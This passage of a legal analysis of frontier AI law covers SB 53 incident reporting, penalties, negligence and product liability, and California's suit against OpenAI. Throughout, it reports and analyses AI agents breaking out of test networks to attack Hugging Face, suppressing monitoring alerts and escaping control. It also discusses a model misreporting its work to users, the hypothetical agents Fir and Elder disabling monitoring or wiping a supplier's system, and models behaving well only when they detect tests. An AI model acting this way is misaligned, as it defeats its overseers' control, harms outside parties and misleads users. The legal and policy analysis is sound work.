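A law can also fail if people can't tell what it forbids. Courts are fairly tolerant of broad words in business regulation and stricter when a law carries criminal penalties or affects speech. The phrase "unreasonable risk" would probably survive, because judges have long experience with the word "reasonable". A ban on releasing a "misaligned" model might fail if the law didn't define the term, because a developer couldn't tell whether the model had to be aligned with its specification, its users or the state. The legislature could avoid this problem by naming the forbidden conduct, the test and the permitted failure rate.

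Due process may also require a fair hearing before or soon after the government takes away something a person is entitled to. Mark and Scher consider this a small obstacle for approval rules, but advise regulators to define when a developer becomes entitled to build or release a model. An intervention power burdens developers less in most respects, but it is more likely to require a hearing, because a company with a product on sale has a stronger claim to one than a company still waiting for permission.

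Courts would check an agency's legal authority more strictly than its technical judgment. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it claims a power of vast economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude from this that approval rules need a new statute. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) also ended judges' deference to an agency's reading of an unclear law. The lack of deference would have hurt Commerce if a court had ruled on the June order, because Commerce's case depended on a novel meaning of "export".

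The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary clear authority, which should satisfy the major questions doctrine. A judge would still decide independently what "imminent" means, but would ask only whether the Secretary reasonably concluded, and explained, that Fir's test results show such a risk. Courts have traditionally deferred a good deal to agencies on scientific predictions, but they defer less if the agency ignores contrary evidence. If five weaker models can do the same thing as the one the government has stopped, the Secretary would need to explain why only that one is an emergency.

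Slow rulemaking may be a bigger practical problem than any constitutional claim. Agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, take comments and respond to them, which can easily take more than a year. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. A test written into a formal rule could be out of date before it took effect, so Congress would do better to set the standard in the statute and let the agency update the tests through a faster process.

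### When federal law overrides the states

California can enforce a shutdown power only as long as Congress doesn't override it. Valid federal law is superior to state law under the Constitution, but a president can't repeal a state statute alone. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 therefore took indirect steps against state AI laws. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, and it threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had burdensome laws. It also called for Congress to pass a law overriding them. SB 53 still took effect, and New York's governor still signed the RAISE Act.

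The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" concerning transparency, outside audits and incident reports, which the order could not do. The auditing category includes any requirement to get certification or other approval before releasing a model, if it relates to catastrophic risk. A state alignment prerequisite based on an outside assessment would therefore almost certainly be invalid. States could still protect children, control their own purchases of AI, regulate the people who use it, and apply general laws that don't single out AI developers.

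California's emergency shutdown order doesn't clearly fall into any of the three categories. The clause that makes the federal procedure exclusive covers only federal officials. California could argue that Congress left the state's power intact, while a developer could argue that a state order conflicts with a federal system designed to balance a model's risks and benefits. The word "new" is also unclear. It could mean obligations that states adopt after the federal law passes, which would leave much of SB 53 in force, or anything beyond what the federal law requires.

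Anthropic's draft would override state laws on broadly the same subjects, according to Baker Botts. CNA notes that in June the company had written that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law". Whether the draft is consistent with that position depends on whether a law counts as strong when its power to stop a model is narrow and requires a judge's approval.

The best argument for a single federal power is that one state's mistake can affect everyone. The June order applied only to foreigners, yet Americans lost access as well. If each of 50 states had a 1% chance of wrongly stopping a given model each year, there would be about a 40% chance each year that at least one did. A developer might block users in one small state, but it could hardly ignore an order from California if its headquarters and engineers were there.

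The argument for state power is that three states have passed frontier AI laws and Congress has not. If a federal law overrode the state laws and then went unenforced, the country would have less protection than it has now. A federal law would also let one administration decide whether to stop a model, and that administration might refuse to act against a company it favors. Congress could reduce the risk of conflicting orders while leaving the states some power, for example by letting a state attorney general ask the same federal court in Washington to stop a model when the Secretary of Commerce has declined to act.

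## Reporting duties, penalties and liability for harm

Officials can stop a dangerous model only if they know about the danger, and they mostly rely on the developer to tell them. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, and one of the incidents it lists is an alignment failure.

### When a model's deception is reportable

The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of reportable incident. Three involve harm: tampering with or theft of model weights that injures or kills someone, harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes, and a loss of control that injures or kills someone. The fourth is a model using "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, which is reportable even if nobody is hurt. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315*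 (2026) uses the same list.

The definition requires the model to deceive its developer. A model that lies to a customer about unfinished work doesn't meet it, although that kind of dishonesty was one reason OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

The behavior also has to happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Without this exclusion, a developer that ran 10,000 tests tempting a model to disable its monitoring would have to consider reporting every time the model succeeded, and so would have a reason to run fewer tests. But the exclusion also keeps some of the best evidence from the state. Fir, the invented model, tried to disable its monitoring in 12 of 400 long tasks. Those attempts would not be reportable if the testers had written the tasks to tempt it. The same attempt during a test of hacking skill might be reportable, because that test has a different purpose.

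Finally, the deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". The law doesn't specify how large an increase is material, or what to compare it with. If the chance of a catastrophe rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, the increase could be called material because it is tenfold, or immaterial because the risk is still remote. The developer makes this judgment first, and if it decides against reporting, the state may never hear of the incident.

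The table applies the definition to events in 2026.

| Event | Reportable under SB 53? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | Uncertain | No known injuries; escaping a test network may not count as deceiving the developer |
| Claude models breach real companies during tests | Probably not | The models' instructions described a simulation, and nothing suggests they deceived Anthropic |
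| OpenAI agent gets past network restrictions in training | Uncertain | It evaded a control, possibly without deceiving anyone |
| OpenAI agents found able to suppress monitoring alerts | Possibly | Hiding alerts during real work would fit well, but the increase in risk would still need to be material |
| GPT-6.1 Astra misreports its work to users | No | It misled users, not its developer |

The fourth event comes from California's lawsuit against OpenAI, described in the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state says OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

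The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Under SB 53, a loss of control is reportable in its own right only if it injures or kills someone. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* attributes this limit to late amendments. The limit excludes most near misses, the events a regulator could learn from with the least harm. The United States has collected confidential reports of aviation near misses since 1976, and pilots who report promptly can often avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation.

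### Fifteen days or 48 hours

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, and the state's November recommendations would cut that deadline to 48 hours. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. In California and Illinois, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

OpenAI found on 20 July that the agents that had attacked Hugging Face were probably its own. If the attack was reportable, California's deadline was 4 August. A 72-hour rule would have moved the deadline to 23 July, and a 48-hour rule to 22 July. But the attack had ended on 13 July, a week before OpenAI's discovery, and a shorter reporting deadline would not have reduced that delay.

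The start date of a reporting period can therefore matter more than its length. In Illinois, the period starts when the developer learns enough facts to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack. Under the Illinois wording, the period could start when staff saw such signs, even if they ignored them. It could not start from signs that nobody noticed, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time to report.

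A short deadline also produces incomplete reports, so both states let a developer file an amended report later. The EU's Code of Practice sets the deadline by type of harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

The reports are exempt from public records laws in both states. California's emergency services office will publish anonymized totals each year from 2027, and the Illinois agency will do so from 2029. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, but customers won't learn from the totals which developers had incidents.

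### False statements, signatures and whistleblowers

Disclosure rules accomplish little if companies can publish false reassurances. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own frameworks. A statement is exempt only if it was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim can break the law.

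Suppose the developer of Elder, a coding agent, announces that Elder exceeds its permissions in fewer than 0.1% of tasks, based on 3,000 test runs with no violations. If the company knew that Elder had recognized 2,700 of those runs as tests, the statement is misleading. If nobody checked whether Elder recognized the tests, the company may have acted in good faith, but the state could argue that a reasonable developer would have checked.

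A watchdog group accused OpenAI in February of breaking SB 53 and its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

Requiring a signature makes a particular person accountable for a claim. In Illinois, the lead auditor signs the audit report to certify its results. The auditor must also examine whether the developer has named senior staff to carry out the law and given them enough authority. Since 2002, American securities law has gone further by requiring the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its financial reports, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. A similar rule for AI would make executives ask harder questions before a release. It should cover facts they can verify, such as whether the company ran the tests it reported,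 because an executive can't honestly certify that a model is aligned.

Outsiders often learn from an employee that a developer's statement is false. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and pass reports to officers and directors at least every quarter. The Illinois amendment defines covered employees the same way.

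This definition could leave out an engineer who configured a test network and noticed it was connected to the internet. California's general whistleblower law would still protect that engineer for reporting a suspected breach of the law, but not necessarily for reporting something dangerous but legal. CalMatters reports that the November recommendations would extend the special protection to contractors and former employees. An employee fired for speaking up can already sue, but the extension would help people who speak up only after they have left, which matters because many safety researchers change jobs.

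### What a violation costs

| Law or bill | Penalty | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Up to $1 million | Per violation |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | First violation, then later ones |
| FRONTIER Act, missing disclosure statement | $10,000 | Per day |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Set case by case |
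| California Unfair Competition Law | Up to $2,500 | Per violation, for each defendant |

A $1 million fine equals about 18 minutes of revenue for a developer that earns $30 billion a year. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $900 million. For a developer just above the states' $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of yearly revenue, which is more noticeable but still less than many safeguards cost.

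The total penalty depends heavily on what counts as one violation, which SB 53 doesn't define. Suppose Elder's developer promised that two engineers would read every suspicious log, then skipped 400 logs over 50 days. The maximum penalty would be $1 million if a court treated this as one broken promise, $50 million if it counted each day, and $400 million if it counted each log. A company can't easily plan around a range that wide, and a state may settle for the low end to avoid litigating how to count violations.

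Counting violations by the day is more predictable and suits a missing document, because the company can end the violation by filing it. Illinois charges developers $1,000 a day for missing a filing they must renew every year, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology vendor. That is only $365,000 over a full year. Daily counting works poorly for a false statement, because the harm depends more on how many people relied on the statement than on how long it stayed online.

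### Suing for negligence

Fines go to the state, so someone who suffers a loss has to sue for compensation. The Illinois bill gave private parties no right to sue over violations, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, but they can still sue under ordinary negligence law.

Suppose Elder finds a password in a customer's files, uses it to enter a supplier's network and wipes the supplier's order system. The supplier loses $40 million. It has no contract with Elder's developer, so it sues for negligence.

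The supplier must first show that the developer owed it a duty of care. California generally holds people responsible for harm they cause by failing to take ordinary care, but its courts rarely allow negligence claims for purely financial losses. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost trade because of a gas leak but suffered no injury or property damage. The supplier would argue that wiped data is damaged property.

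The next element is breach, which means the developer failed to take reasonable care. The supplier might show that a $2 million monitor would have eliminated a 10% chance of this loss, which amounts to an expected loss of $4 million.

To prove causation, the supplier must show that the monitor would probably have stopped Elder. The developer might answer that the customer left the password exposed and the supplier failed to protect its network. These facts probably wouldn't defeat the claim if the developer could have foreseen them, but if the jury put 25% of the blame on the supplier, its award would fall to $30 million. Causation is harder to prove when a model only gives a criminal information, because the criminal might have found it elsewhere.

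Finally, the supplier must have suffered damage. If Elder had entered the network and left without changing anything, the supplier could recover little beyond the cost of investigating, even if the model's behavior was alarming.

A published framework could serve as evidence of breach. A jury can usually consider a company's departure from its own safety rules, though those rules don't by themselves define reasonable care. The supplier could also argue that breaking SB 53 creates a presumption of negligence. California allows that presumption when the violation causes the kind of harm the law was meant to prevent and the victim is the kind of person it was meant to protect. But a judge might well decide that SB 53 was meant to prevent catastrophes, not a $40 million loss.

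A failed audit could be even more useful to the supplier, because it shows that the developer knew about the problem. If the developer ignored a clear warning, the supplier might also ask for punitive damages. This risk gives developers another reason to promise little and commission narrow audits, unless a legislature sets a minimum for what promises and audits must cover.

California law limits the legal risk of fixing a problem. Plaintiffs can't use later improvements to prove earlier negligence, though they may use them to show that a safer design was possible. This rule would apply to the stronger agent controls and more isolated test environments that OpenAI says it has added since July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

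### Liability without proof of carelessness

Under strict liability, a company is liable for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. Plaintiffs often claim negligence as well. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026), a suit over the death of Alice Carrier, her family alleges under both theories that ChatGPT had a defective design and inadequate warnings. The San Francisco Superior Court is coordinating several similar suits from Los Angeles and San Francisco as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Florida has pleaded strict liability, negligence and other claims against OpenAI and Sam Altman, according to PPC Land (2026).

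Courts haven't settled whether an AI model is a product or a service, and strict liability normally covers only products. If a model is a product, California law gives plaintiffs an unusual advantage. Once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This rule resembles the FRONTIER Act's standard with the burden of proof on the developer, but it applies only after someone is hurt.

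The best argument for strict liability is that nobody has established what careful alignment work looks like. If victims have to prove carelessness, they may fail because the whole industry lacks a good test, and developers then have less reason to pay for research into a better one. Strict liability also gives companies a reason to limit how widely they use a risky model.

However, developers don't collect all the benefits of their models, so making them pay for all the harm could keep useful models off the market. Strict liability could also make a developer pay for what a determined criminal does with a well-designed tool. Courts would still face part of the negligence dispute, because they would have to decide how often an agent may misbehave before its design counts as "defective". These objections are weaker when a company's own agents break out of a test, since no customer chose the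 task and the victim couldn't protect itself through a contract.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. The court presumes the product was defective if the developer refuses a court order to disclose relevant evidence, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule designed to prevent the kind of harm the person suffered. When technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court can also presume it if the claimant shows that it is likely.

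Manufacturers remain liable for defects in updates they control. They can avoid liability by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless national law removes that defense. This defense could become the main dispute in alignment cases. A developer might argue that no known test could have revealed a model's hidden tendency, and a claimant might reply that researchers had already published evidence of it in other models.

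Under the directive, individuals can claim compensation for death, injury, recognized psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not for property or data used only for work. Elder's supplier and a company in Hugging Face's position would therefore have to rely on national negligence law.

### Insurance and losses too big to pay

Liability deters developers, like assessors, only up to the amount they can pay. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected loss to society is $1 billion, but the developer can lose only $50 billion, so its expected loss is $50 million. Even under strict liability, it would expect to save money by skipping a $100 million safeguard that eliminates the risk.

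Compulsory insurance would help with smaller losses. An insurer that covers the first $500 million of damage has a reason to inspect test networks and charge careless companies more, but no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $1 trillion. Insurers also depend on claims arriving separately. If one faulty model update disrupts 10,000 customers, they all claim at once.

Since 1957, American law has capped the liability of nuclear reactor operators. Operators now buy private insurance, and after a serious accident they would all contribute to a shared pool. Liability is capped at the combined total, about $16 billion, and Congress would decide what to do about any further losses. A similar pool for AI would compensate more victims than one bankrupt company could. It would also give developers a financial interest in each other's safety, though it would not be a full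 deterrent.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed using punitive damages in smaller cases to charge developers for catastrophes they could never pay for. If 1,000 incidents like Elder's happen for every $1 trillion disaster, each would carry an extra $1 billion in punitive damages. This would give companies a reason to prevent near misses. But nobody knows how many such incidents happen for every disaster, and the U.S. Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, or $360 million for a $40 million loss.

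### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, becoming the first state to sue over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The California Attorney General's complaint, *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, is against the foundation, its company OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 unidentified defendants.

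The state alleges under the Unfair Competition Law that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while failing to follow its own policies and removing safeguards during experiments. It also alleges that OpenAI's agents accessed outside systems without authorization, including foreign government databases with sensitive health information. In another incident, agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

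California's second claim is that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, the legal term for conduct that interferes with the rights of a whole community. The state argues that the potential harm of unsafe tests outweighs their social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

The state wants injunctions, civil penalties, the return of money or property that OpenAI acquired through unfair competition, and the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct. At $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants, 80 losses of control would cost only $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counts each misleading communication as a violation. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of about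 240,000 violations. A developer could therefore owe more under an old consumer law than under SB 53.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company has published, its stronger safeguards, and its new framework for identifying misaligned agents. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general. The state alleges instead that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that California also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. No court has ruled on these claims. The figure of 80 is OpenAI's own count of cases of lost control, not of confirmed attacks.

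The deception claim looks stronger than the nuisance claim because the state can compare specific public assurances with internal records. The state doesn't have to prove that a model was misaligned or that anyone at OpenAI meant to deceive. OpenAI could reply that some of its statements were too general for anyone to rely on.

Courts have split over using nuisance law against whole industries. A California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against lead paint makers in 2017, while Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned one against an opioid manufacturer in 2021. Hugging Face is also a single company, so California will need to show that the testing threatens a considerable number of people.

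OpenAI may not gain much by arguing that other laboratories have the same difficulties. In a 1932 case about tugboats without radios, Judge Learned Hand wrote that an entire industry can lag in adopting precautions. Still, if no laboratory can reliably contain its agents, a judge will find it hard to write an order that OpenAI can obey without stopping the tests. An order to isolate test networks and watch the agents would be easier to define. Such an order would work like a prerequisite for testing, but it would apply only to OpenAI and only after an attack.

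### Whether a certificate should protect the developer

Legislators removed the presumption of reasonable care for certified models from SB 813, but any compulsory audit scheme could revive the argument for such legal protection.

Supporters of a liability shield argue that it would give companies a reason to accept demanding assessments voluntarily. Jurors who have heard about a disaster may think it was easy to foresee, whereas a certificate would record what experts thought beforehand. A developer that does everything an assessor asks could also fairly complain if a jury later applies a different standard.

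The presumption might have changed the law less than either side expected, since a person suing for negligence already has to prove carelessness. It could still have encouraged early settlements on terms that favored developers, or helped developers end weak cases before trial. It would have mattered much more if courts had extended it to strict liability, where taking care is normally no defense.

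The main objection to a strong liability shield for developers of certified models is that a certificate can be wrong in ways the developer is best placed to discover. A model that recognizes when it is being tested, and behaves well only then, can earn a certificate and later cause harm at a customer's site. The shield would leave the victim with the loss and weaken the developer's reason to keep looking for the problem.

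American law gives medical device makers more protection from lawsuits when the government has reviewed their device more thoroughly. In 1996 the Supreme Court refused to shield the maker of a device that regulators had cleared mainly because it resembled an older one. In 2008 it held that full federal approval of a device blocks many lawsuits under state law. SB 813's certificates would have been closer to the 1996 case, since private assessors would have issued them without a proven method for testing alignment.

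A state that still wanted to reward certification could protect certified developers from punitive damages without reducing victims' compensation. The protection should end if the developer withheld evidence from the assessor, changed the model significantly, or learned of a serious failure and kept the model running.
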